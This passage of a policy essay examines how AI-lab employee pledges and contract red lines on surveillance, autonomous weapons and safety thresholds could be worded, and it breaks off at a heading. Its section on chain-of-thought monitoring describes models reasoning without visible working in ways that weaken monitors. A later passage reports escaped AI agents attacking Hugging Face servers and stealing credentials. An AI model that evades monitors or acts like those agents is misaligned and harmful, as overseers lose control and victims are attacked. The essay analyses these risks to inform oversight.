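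Critics focused on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that the qualification was a "get out of jail free card". Tillipman agreed that the text had improved but thought it still left the government a large loophole.

They were thinking of section 702 of FISA, under which the NSA may not "intentionally target" people in the United States. The NSA still collected many Americans' messages while targeting foreigners, and classed that collection as incidental or inadvertent. In 2011 it got a court's approval to search the messages it had kept for information about particular Americans. In the Model Penal Code's terms, an agency that targets foreigners while practically certain that it will also collect Americans' messages acts knowingly rather than purposely. A ban on intentional surveillance may therefore not cover this collection,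 but a ban on reckless surveillance would.

Carson then imagined how a hostile Pentagon lawyer might read the amendment. FISA defines surveillance mainly as intercepting communications, so the lawyer could argue that analysing data the government has bought is not "surveillance". "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest following someone over time, so the Pentagon could still ask the model who had visited a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York. Even "the Department understands" might be weaker than a plain statement that the contract prohibits something. Carson was unsure whether anyone would argue this, and a group Carson co-founded receives some of its funding from Anthropic. But the argument doesn't strain FISA's definition, and a sentence defining "surveillance" and "tracking" would have blocked most of it.

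Such doubts tend to favour whoever wants to carry out the disputed act. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke it. But if OpenAI thought its odds in court were only even, it might well tolerate a probable breach, because ending the contract and then losing could be very expensive. A signatory who has to resign over "intentional" surveillance faces a similar risk.

Outsiders still can't read the whole contract. The Intercept sued the government for documents, and in those it obtained, officials had blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's contract. OpenAI told the outlet that the signed agreement contains its red lines. One released document would have obliged OpenAI to supply models with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer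 first confirmed that this was the signed version, then retracted the confirmation. OpenAI says it was a draft and that it had rejected the wording. If a pledge's trigger depended on the exact text of a classified contract, signatories could spend months on a dispute like this one.

### Google's "should not"

Google amended its contract on 27 April to allow classified work. Its wording sounds closer to the employees' letters than OpenAI's does. Under the wording that The Next Web quotes, Google's AI is not meant for, and "should not be used for", mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". A parenthesis adds that autonomous weapons include target selection. This is the most precise part of the sentence, but it is also quite broad, because it could cover a model that only selects targets while people do the firing.

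Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told reporters that the wording "should not be used for" has no legal weight. As The Decoder explains, it means that such uses are unwelcome, but the Pentagon would not break the contract by going ahead with them. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, added that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to act between identifying a target and firing at it. The phrase about oversight may also apply to both halves of the sentence, in which case Google would be objecting only to mass surveillance without such oversight.

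Another clause denies Google any right "to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. Turner, still at the company, complained publicly that Google was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

Google defended the deal as a responsible way to support national security. A spokesperson told the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*) that Google offered access to commercial models on standard industry terms and remained committed to a consensus against both uses "without appropriate human oversight". The quoted words repeat the most open phrase in the contract.

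Google's conduct was stricter than its contract at least once. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after advancing in the competition. The Next Web reports that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, though Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". A company can therefore refuse a weapons project without a written red line requiring it to. But employees could not have predicted this decision from the contract, and they can't require Google to make the same choice again.

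### The 2018 weapons pledge

Some of Google's leaders had already signed the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge in 2018, declaring that they would "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. The more than 5,000 people who have signed it include Dean and two founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. DeepMind also signed as an organisation.

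Turner's account, which follows, includes private events that outsiders can't check. Early in 2026, Turner concluded that a hundred engineers threatening to quit would not move Google, but that one person it could hardly replace might. Dean seemed the obvious choice because he co-leads the company's Gemini models and had publicly criticised the government's immigration raids. Turner also reasoned that Dean, by signing the pledge, had in effect already agreed to leave if Google gave the Pentagon its models for all lawful uses, because his work on those models would then support autonomous weapons.

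Turner and Dean had lunch on 17 March. Turner won't describe the conversation, except to say that Dean didn't take up a proposal to lead an oversight body for military contracts. Earlier that month, Dean had signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, which Turner calls a big move for a Google executive. Google signed its own contract six weeks after the lunch, and Dean stayed at the company. Turner resigned over the contract and knows of only one other person who did, a director in Android security.

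Turner infers that Dean never threatened to leave, because the contract contains no binding concession to people who shared his concerns. Turner is guessing about private conversations, and Dean might have pressed hard for concessions without getting them. Dean does not appear to have answered Turner in public. In its statements about the deal, Google defends the terms but doesn't address whether staff who signed the pledge can keep working on Gemini.

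The pledge's wording leaves Dean a good deal of room for interpretation. It describes the weapons fairly clearly, as ones that select and engage targets without human intervention, but "support" could mean anything from designing a drone to paying taxes. It also covers what signers do themselves and never mentions their employers. To argue that the pledge calls for a resignation, Turner has to claim that the contract permits autonomous weapons, that the Pentagon wants them and will probably use Gemini in them, and that anyone who improves Gemini therefore supports them. A signer can accept most of this and still stay, by pointing out that nobody has shown Gemini in such a weapon or that the contract discourages that use.

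Turner replies that the contract merely keeps signers from finding out, and that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". That seems a fair moral criticism, since a company that gives up any say over how its customer uses a model can't offer its own ignorance as proof that the use is harmless. But the pledge doesn't contain that argument, and signers never agreed to it. They promised not to take part but didn't promise to resign, and each signer was left to work out what the promise would mean if their employer took part.

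A more precise pledge might have failed for a different reason. Hardly anyone in 2018 expected one general-purpose model to serve both office workers and the military, so drafters would probably have listed weapons projects that a person could decline to join. The word "support" was open enough to remain relevant eight years later, but if Turner had signed the pledge as Dean did, the two could have drawn opposite conclusions from the same sentence.

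### Can a principle be a weighing?

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has defended a more flexible approach. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Google promised not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Google's 2018 AI principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance. In February 2025, Google dropped those prohibitions in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. When an interviewer later asked whether he had compromised, he said that nothing had changed about the principles. He said the fundamental one had always been to weigh the benefits, which must "substantially outweigh the risk of harm".

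Turner answered that this is not a principle, because people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later when the benefits look large. Turner also argued that Google could not do the weighing, because it doesn't know what the military does with the model under an "all lawful use" contract.

Hassabis's best argument, from the DeepMind book *The Infinity Machine*, is that creating bright lines years in advance is unrealistic because "you'll probably draw the lines in the wrong places". Legal theorists make the same case for standards, and the history of the 2018 pledge gives it some support. But when a court applies a standard, someone other than the defendant weighs the considerations. Under Hassabis's version, the company that wants the contract also decides whether the benefits are large enough. Employees who disagree can't point to a rule it has broken,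 so they lack the kind of shared signal that citizens in Weingast's model need to resist a ruler together.

Turner slightly overstates the case, because a test of substantial benefit can be a real commitment if people apply it honestly. But it is still a poor trigger for a pledge, because signatories would need to know the benefits and harms of work they aren't allowed to see.

### Defining the uses or refusing the work

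Turner also wrote a 25-page framework of contract language and oversight that Google could have offered the Pentagon as a counterproposal. It replaces the two familiar phrases with defined uses.

Turner's framework restricts "profiling" rather than "surveillance", because "surveillance" suggests collecting data and the danger lies in what a model concludes from the data. The framework bars the company's AI from turning bulk data into intelligence about individuals who are not already "specific, identified subjects" of an investigation. That would stop the search for people who had visited the mosque in Tulsa, whether or not FISA counts the search as surveillance. The restriction protects foreigners as well as Americans. It still permits analysis of identified suspects, research on aggregate data, and work in war zones that helps protect civilians.

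The framework bars the AI from weapons systems that select and engage targets without "appropriate human control over each engagement". The word "appropriate" weakened Google's contract, but here "over each engagement" limits it, because general supervision of a campaign would not be enough. The standard also applies when the company supplies only one component of a targeting system. It exempts logistics, research and development, and defences against incoming munitions.

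These exceptions make the lines easier for the military to accept, but they also leave room for creative compliance, as any detailed text does. For example, a company could describe an early autonomous weapon as research and development. Turner tried to limit this by including a right to learn how the military would use a system lawfully and checks by a neutral auditor. Turner says an expert on military law called the framework "actually pretty good". Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate it, but Turner never received an assessment, and the Pentagon never had to respond to the language.

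In late April, more than 600 other employees took a much simpler approach and signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. According to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*, they argued that harmful uses such as lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance could otherwise happen without employees' knowledge. The signatories included more than 20 directors, vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers. Turner thought the letter drew the line in the wrong place, but he signed it too because it seemed better than having no line.

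The wordings work differently in two invented cases. In the first, an analyst runs the Tulsa mosque search on location and travel records that the government has bought. In the second, a model picks targets for a group of drones while an officer watches and can call off the attack but doesn't approve each strike. The table gives a plain reading of each text.

| Wording | Search of bought records | Drones that an officer can call off |
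|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two lines | Unclear, since one search may not be "mass" surveillance | Probably allowed, since a human is still in the loop |
| OpenAI's contract, February | Probably allowed if lawful | Allowed unless law or Pentagon policy requires more control |
| OpenAI's contract, March | Disputed, since it may not be "surveillance" or "tracking" | Same as in February |
| Google's contract, April | Discouraged at most | Discouraged at most, if watching is not "appropriate" oversight |
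| Turner's framework | Banned | Probably banned, since nobody controls each engagement |
| No classified work | Google refuses the contract if the work is classified | Google refuses the contract if the work is classified |

A lawyer could dispute most of the entries above the last row. Refusing classified work avoids those disputes because employees need to know only whether the company has agreed to work on classified systems, not what the analyst or the officer did.

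That simplicity makes the line cover both too much and too little. Google would have to turn down classified translation or cyber defence work that few of the signatories feared. It could still supply the same model for unclassified work, and The Next Web reported that its AI was already available to three million Pentagon personnel for such work. An analyst could also run the search about the mosque as unclassified work, since commercially bought records need not be classified.

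Employees could still have applied this line quickly. Google never announced the April deal to its staff, and Turner learned of it from a group chat. But Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported a Pentagon official's confirmation the day after the signing, and a Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company had amended its contract. Lawyers were still arguing about what "appropriate human oversight" meant, but nobody disputed that Google had agreed to classified work.

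## How quickly do technical triggers go out of date?

The 2018 weapons pledge was still relevant to Google's business after eight years, partly because "support" is such a loose word. A trigger based on a technical measurement usually goes out of date much sooner. Even if it was exactly right when people signed, two years later it may apply to conduct that no longer worries anyone, such as training a model that was remarkable then and is ordinary now. It may also miss a danger that arises in a way the measurement doesn't capture.

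### Training compute

Lawmakers have often based thresholds on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 covers models that took more than 10^26. A pledge could use either number. For example, it could take effect if the lab trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and no outside review. The lab knows how many operations it used, so there is little room to dispute whether it crossed the threshold.

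People fear what the model can do, though, and labs keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. The table applies those rates to a model that took 10^26 operations to train when people signed the pledge.

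| Compute needed halves every | Operations needed two years later | Time until 10^25 operations are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 3.6 × 10^24 | 17 months |
| 8 months | 1.25 × 10^25 | 27 months |
| 14 months | 3.0 × 10^25 | 47 months |

At the middle rate, the tenfold gap between the European and Californian numbers equals a little over two years of progress. The estimate uses models from 2012 to 2023, so the current rate could be quite different.

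Whether the trigger becomes too strict or too lax depends on why the drafters chose the number. If they thought a model of that size could help someone build a biological weapon, the trigger misses more dangerous models every year, because the same capability takes less compute over time. If they wanted to catch only the largest and least understood models, the trigger catches more and more ordinary ones as labs buy more chips. The same trigger can miss dangerous models and catch ordinary ones at once. The EU's legislators anticipated this and gave the European Commission power to change the threshold as methods and hardware improve, but a pledge has no such body to update it.

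Drafters could use a measure closer to ability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A lower loss means better prediction, and the measure reflects gains from more efficient training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

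The figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, show how large the omission is. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137, while its o3 had a worse loss, about 0.902, and scored 149. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, the more capable model.

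Anthropic also warns, according to oaoage, that such a limit could push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The trigger would then go out of date faster, because labs would shift their effort to work it doesn't measure. Employees at several labs also couldn't use the same loss limit, since each lab measures loss with its own code. California's compute threshold copes better with a shift to reinforcement learning, because it counts that as well as the first stage of training.

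Broad definitions last longer. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which uses of a lab's compute advance AI capabilities. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects, and they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that matters. They point out that counting all of a lab's work would meet their requirements. That definition would cover any new training method, but it would discourage safety research along with everything else, so they propose a narrower and more complicated one.

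### Benchmark scores

A trigger could instead name a test, which measures a model's ability regardless of how the lab achieved it. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, is a set of original mathematics problems, the hardest of which can take a specialist several days. When Epoch launched the top tier, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news story, reported that AI had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

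A pledge written in July 2025 might have been set to take effect if the lab released a model scoring above 50% on Tier 4 without an outside review. At the time, that score would have seemed far off and a sign of extraordinary capability. Fourteen months later, a commercial model had passed it, and cheap models probably will before long. The test also stops distinguishing strong models from stronger ones. Epoch scores models on 41 private problems, so 97.6% means 40 right answers, and a vastly more capable model could get only one more.

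The test itself also changed. In June 2026 Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 problems and removed seven, which left 43. A model that had solved 21 of the original 50 (42%) and failed all seven of the removed problems would now score 49%. If one corrected answer also matched what the model had given, it would have 22 of 43, or 51%, and the trigger would fire even though nobody had retrained the model. A pledge that names only "FrontierMath Tier 4" doesn't specify which version counts.

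A lab may also have some control over the test used in its employees' pledge. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it, so FrontierMath would be an odd test for a pledge by OpenAI's own staff.

Epoch has already introduced a harder test. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and gave five models $300 each per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) and the other four solved none. Researchers can switch to the new test immediately, but a pledge that names the old one doesn't change. The same model might also get a very different score if a lab spent $30,000 per problem, so a trigger that specifies a score without a budget is less precise than it looks.

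Drafters would more likely choose a test of something dangerous, but those tests age in the same way. Karnofsky (2024) explained in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that if a model fails an easy test about biological weapons, it is clearly far from being able to help build one, but once models pass, the test can't show whether they are dangerous. Karnofsky proposed adding "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run, such as seeing whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon.

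By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, as the company explained when it rewrote its safety framework (Anthropic, 2026). It had supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. A trigger tied to a laboratory trial would go out of date more slowly than one tied to a quick test, but signatories might not get the result until after the next model exists.

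### Monitoring visible reasoning

Some triggers need no number because they name a safety practice the lab must keep up. Many leading models write out their reasoning before they act, and labs use other software to check this "chain of thought" for signs of misconduct. A pledge could take effect if the lab runs AI agents without this monitoring. Employees who work on the agents could probably find out whether the monitor was running.

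In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called monitoring models through their reasoning promising but warned that it might be fragile. In March 2026 OpenAI still found its models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had concluded that models will become harder to monitor this way as they grow more intelligent.

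The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has tracked the same change. In May 2026, AISI judged that existing oversight methods largely worked well but depended on features of current models that might not last. In December, the institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of those features were weakening, some faster than expected.

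One of the institute's measures is how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing out its working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can do this much without visible reasoning can presumably plan other things without it too.

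The trigger still has some value because AISI considers monitoring useful, especially against misconduct that takes long reasoning, and a lab that switched it off would lose a real safeguard. But a lab can run the monitor every day, never break the pledge, and still catch less and less misconduct. This can happen without anyone trying to get around the pledge, unlike creative compliance, which involves relabelling releases or rewriting minutes.

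Good conduct could also set off the same trigger. OpenAI notes that monitors can look at a model's actions or internal activity instead of its written reasoning. If one of those methods becomes clearly better and the lab stops monitoring written reasoning, the pledge would commit signatories to resigning over an improvement.

The trigger about the evaluator's report goes out of date more slowly because it leaves the choice of tests to the evaluator, who can change them. But if the available tests can no longer show whether a model is dangerous, the lab can wait for a report that contains little useful information.

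Drafters might prefer a published measure of how well oversight works. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers one, along with measures of how much AI research AI itself performs and how the company divides its compute. Such figures are more informative about safety than the mere presence of a monitor. But the company still chooses how to calculate them, and a red line based on them would go out of date just as one based on any other score would.

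### How Anthropic revised its thresholds

Labs have had the same trouble with their own safety frameworks, and Anthropic has documented this in unusual detail. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its first, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The February 2026 rewrite moved away from that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

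One reason Anthropic gave was that capability levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, because no one could tell whether a model approaching a threshold had crossed it. It also said that governments had done less than it hoped. And it doubted that a single company could provide the safeguards required at the highest levels, citing a RAND report that calls the strictest level of security for a model's weights "currently not possible".

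The threshold for automating AI research shows how judgement can replace a test. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Rather than rely on those assessments alone, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. A pledge triggered by this threshold would have looked like a rule, but by then it would have worked largely as a standard applied by the lab's own staff.

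Anthropic's log of revisions also includes smaller matters that would affect a pledge. In 2024 the company admitted finishing a set of tests three days after a three-month deadline, partly to improve their quality. It then lengthened the interval to six months. If employees had promised to resign if the lab broke its own safety framework, the three-day delay would have triggered that promise.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified a threshold about AI compressing two years of progress into one, after readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or only researchers' productivity. In May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer covered sophisticated insiders, the same month it began applying the matching safeguards. The change may have been sensible, since stopping expert employees from stealing a model is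 extremely hard. But if a pledge refers to "the lab's security standard", the lab can loosen the trigger by editing a footnote.

Naming a particular version would prevent that, but it would also lock in requirements that the lab may later consider impossible to meet. Signatories who had named the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy would now be holding the company to a pause it no longer promises. Some would be pleased, but others might agree with Anthropic that the old requirements were a mistake.

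### Pressure to find the line uncrossed

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives another reason for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down alone, perhaps for years, if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

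Karnofsky is defending a change he had pushed for, and outsiders can't check what effect the pressure had. Still, he worked close to these decisions, and the admission doesn't flatter his employer. A critic could reply that a red line is useless if it puts nobody under pressure, and that Anthropic removed the line instead of resisting the temptation.

Both can be right, because the effect of pressure depends on how the lab can respond to it. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. That goal was ambitious but turned out to be achievable, so people under pressure could respond by building better safeguards. At the higher thresholds they had no realistic way to meet the requirements, so the easiest thing to change was the measurement.

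A pledge would add to this pressure, since the lab could lose hundreds of employees as well as time after a positive finding. Suppose the trigger is a score of 50% on some test of dangerous ability, and three defensible ways of scoring the model give 46%, 51% and 54%. The lab could avoid the trigger without falsifying anything by choosing the method that gives 46%, and the staff who choose it may sincerely think it the best.

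A trigger covering models that the lab *treats* as High in cybersecurity would have avoided part of the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, but the same pressure weakens it. OpenAI gave that model the rating as a precaution, and a company that expected employees to walk out as a result might have waited for firmer evidence. Drafters can reduce the problem by tying the pledge to an outsider's finding or to a missing safeguard that the lab is able to supply.

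### Standards drift too

Open wording has no number that can go out of date, and John Braithwaite prefers principles to rules in changing fields. But the meaning of an open term like "reckless" can also change while the text stays the same.

The Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness also requires that the disregard of risk be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. For a lab, the obvious comparison is with other labs, so many signatories will judge whether a release was reckless by asking whether it was much worse than what other labs do.

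Suppose signatories call a release reckless if it carries twice the risk of a typical one, and labs accept 20% more risk each year. After four years, a typical release carries 1.2^4, or about 2.07, times the original risk. Signatories would then consider this level of risk normal, though they would have called it reckless when they signed. This could happen without anyone amending the pledge, and each year's change would be small enough to miss.

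Monitoring could drift in this way. If visible reasoning becomes less informative at every lab, a lab that releases poorly monitored agents will look no worse than its competitors. Anthropic's new policy also involves comparing labs. Karnofsky explains that if the company goes ahead with high-risk systems, it must document how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors. This information is useful, but a lab can do better than its rivals and still be reckless.

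Practice can also become stricter. According to its *Measurements* post, Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations, with access like that of its own risk staff. If the other labs follow, a release without such evaluators may seem reckless in 2028, though few people would have thought so in 2025. This is the usual argument for standards, and it is a good one when practice is improving.

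Courts can partly guard against drift in the wrong direction. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although few other tugs carried them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Signatories can reason in the same way, but they would have to condemn the habits of the industry they work in. Someone who signed in 2026 and someone who signed in 2029 may also have different ideas of normal conduct, and so apply the same word differently without either of them misreading it.

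### Asking everyone to sign again

Anthropic could correct its thresholds because it controls the policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, the fifth version in under five months. Employees did not have to agree to any of these versions, whereas new wording in a pledge binds only the employees who pledge again.

Small losses at each revision add up. If 300 people have signed and 90% of the remaining signatories agree to each revision, 270 are left after one revision, 197 after four and 177 after five. With a participation threshold of 200, the fourth revision would disable the pledge, even though 90% agreed each time. If 97% agreed each time, about 258 would be left after five revisions. Those who drop out may just be too busy to read the new text, rather than opposed to it.

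Switching to a new version is awkward as well. If 180 of the 300 signatories have accepted the new version and 120 are still on the old one, neither group reaches a threshold of 200, which gives a lab that wants to cross the line an opportunity to do so. If the drafters plan ahead, they can avoid this by keeping everyone bound by the old text until enough people have signed the new one.

People may distrust a revision even when it is an improvement. Karnofsky complains that outsiders treated Anthropic's policy as a "sacred cow" and saw any loosening as dishonourable. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had shared that view of revisions. Signatories are likely to be just as suspicious of a colleague who proposes to relax a trigger shortly before a major release.

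Signatories could agree at the start that a committee or a two-thirds vote can amend the text for everyone. That makes corrections quick, but it asks people to stake their jobs on wording they haven't seen. An engineer might sign because the trigger is a missing report, which is easy to recognise, then be outvoted a year later and find that the pledge now covers something else.

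## How can precise and open wording be combined?

A pledge is hard to amend because changes need a new round of signatures, so its drafters need wording that still works in cases they didn't foresee. Drafters of statutes and contracts often describe the familiar cases precisely and add open wording for the rest, or start with an open term and define part of it precisely. A trigger written in either way is a hybrid. Each kind of hybrid corrects a particular fault and may leave others uncorrected, so drafters have to know which fault they most want to correct.

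### A list with an open ending

A catalog is a form of wording that lists specific items with something in common and ends with a clause covering others of the same kind. In *Catalogs*, Parchomovsky and Stein (2015) explain this form, which they think legal theorists have overlooked. Their example, adapted from Michigan law, is a rule against leaving a "dog, cat, or another pet" unattended in a parked car.

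The list works as a rule, so a judge can't acquit someone who left a dog in the car, however good the excuse. "Another pet" needs interpretation, but the judge may consider only whether people ordinarily keep the animal at home as they keep cats and dogs, not whether protecting it would reduce cruelty. A hamster probably qualifies, but an alligator doesn't, even if somebody has adopted one and it suffers just as much in the heat.

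Under American bankruptcy law, people who go bankrupt cannot escape debts that arise from embezzlement, larceny, or "fraud or defalcation" while managing other people's money. "Defalcation" could mean any failure to meet an obligation, but in 2013 the Supreme Court limited it to conduct about as blameworthy as the other items on the list.

A pledge could use the same structure to cover dangers its drafters haven't imagined. Suppose the trigger fires if the lab releases a model before the evaluator has reported, releases one against the evaluator's advice, "or does anything similar". In the earlier case, where a lab keeps a dangerous model to run its own computers, a signatory might call this similar because nobody outside has checked the model. The lab's lawyer would have a good case that it isn't, because both listed items are releases. Drafters could prevent this argument by adding an internal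 example to the list, such as letting an unreviewed model control the company's servers. The items would then have only the missing or ignored outside check in common, so more kinds of conduct would count as similar.

The choice of examples therefore determines how much a residual clause covers, and readers may still disagree about what the examples share. Ziemnick (2025) notes in *The Association Game* that interpreters struggle to find the common theme of a list, and that some scholars suspect judges of using the method to bring in their own policy preferences. In *Fischer v. United States* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted a law that first forbids tampering with documents and then forbids "otherwise" obstructing an official proceeding. Prosecutors had used the second part against people who stormed the Capitol in January 2021. Both sides agreed that the second part covered something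 beyond the first, but the justices split six to three over how much. The majority limited it to interference with evidence and other things used in the proceeding. Several hundred signatories are unlikely to agree more readily, especially on a mixed list. For example, it is hard to say what a missing report from an evaluator has in common with a contract for classified work, which some Google employees wanted their company to refuse altogether.

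A residual clause also does not fix over-inclusion. An urgent repair that the lab ships without a report still triggers the pledge, just as the dog's owner still breaks the law.

### A clause against avoidance

David Weisbach, an American tax scholar, argued in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that a rule's mishandling of a rare case does more harm in tax than in most fields, because the case does not stay rare. When advisers find an unusual transaction that the rules undertax, they sell it to every client who can use it. Legislators add a rule to stop it, advisers find another gap, and the tax code gets longer. Weisbach's remedy is an open clause that lets the authorities disregard transactions designed to exploit the literal text. The precise rules can then stay short, because they no longer have to cover every unusual case.

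The US Treasury adopted a clause like this for partnerships in the 1990s. Britain adopted its version in 2013. It applies to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, and the tax authority must ask an independent panel for an opinion before using the clause.

A pledge could treat any step that the lab takes mainly to escape the trigger as a breach. A lab that offered its new model to a hundred thousand people as a "research preview" would then risk the walkout it was trying to avoid. In the earlier example, a lab gained 10 by stopping at a precise line and 13 by relabelling its release to get around the line. Suppose an anti-avoidance clause creates a probability q that relabelling will lead to a walkout, which would lose the lab L. Relabelling is then worth

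13 − q × L,

so the lab does better to stop at the line if q is more than 3/L. That is 37.5% if L is 8 and 25% if L is 12. The clause can therefore deter evasion even if signatories would fail to use it more than half the time. When "reckless" was the whole trigger, by contrast, a lab with an L of 8 ignored the pledge completely. Doubt does less damage in an anti-avoidance clause because the threat only has to outweigh the 3 units that evasion would add.

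Managers' motives can be hard to prove. The tax advisers McBarnet studied learned to record a business purpose in the minutes, and a lab could do the same for its research preview. Drafters can reduce this problem by referring to effects instead of motives, for example by counting as a release anything that gives outsiders the same access. Signatories would then need to know only how many people could use the model and for what. However, an honest trial with several thousand testers might also count as a release.

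### A presumption that the lab can rebut

The EU AI Act sets a precise compute threshold but lets developers contest its result. A developer whose model crosses 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may present evidence that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The model is presumed to pose systemic risk unless the developer persuades the Commission otherwise.

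A pledge could similarly treat a missing evaluator's report as a breach unless the lab shows that the release was an urgent repair. This addresses over-inclusion, which a residual clause can't do. It also requires the lab to explain the release, which is sensible because the lab has the evidence. If managers refuse to discuss the release, the missing report counts as a breach.

Changing the default can matter a great deal when opinion is divided. Suppose each of the 100 signatories in the earlier example, judging independently, has a 50% chance of finding the lab's excuse convincing. If 60 of them must conclude that the lab has committed a breach, the pledge takes effect about 3% of the time. If a missing report instead counts as a breach unless 60 of them accept the excuse, it takes effect about 97% of the time.

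That result depends on signatories keeping their word. In a typical case, about half the group would have to resign over a release they thought the lab had justified, and nobody could force them to. A presumption also gives the lab a reason to prepare documents that make any release look responsible. If the lab may offer any good reason, signatories must again judge whether the release was reckless, although the lab now has to persuade them that it wasn't. Drafters can preserve more of the precise rule by specifying which excuses count and how soon the lab must present them.

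### Numbers for an open term

Drafters can also attach figures to an open term. California's SB 53, for example, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

The model must also contribute in one of several listed ways: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight; doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

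The figures specify how bad the harm has to be, so signatories don't need to argue about whether a chatbot that insults people is a catastrophe. The figures should also stay useful longer than a compute threshold, since more efficient training doesn't change how bad it is for 50 people to die. But they don't specify how likely the harm has to be, which "foreseeable" and "material" leave as open as "substantial" does in the Model Penal Code.

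Signatories could still disagree about OpenAI's escaped models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's corporate restructuring, describes how around 700 AI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, ran code on its production servers and stole internal credentials. The agents had evaded their developer's control, which is one of the listed routes to catastrophe, but they killed nobody, and nobody has reported damage anywhere near $1 billion. One signatory could argue that the attack revealed a material risk of something far worse, while another could regard it as an expensive embarrassment, and the figures for deaths and damage wouldn't settle the disagreement.

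Employees who borrowed this definition would also adopt limits that suited California's legislature. Sixty deaths in sixty separate incidents would not count, because the law requires a single incident. Lawful activity by the federal government would not count either, which would exclude much of the military work that employees at Google and OpenAI protested.

### The AGI clause

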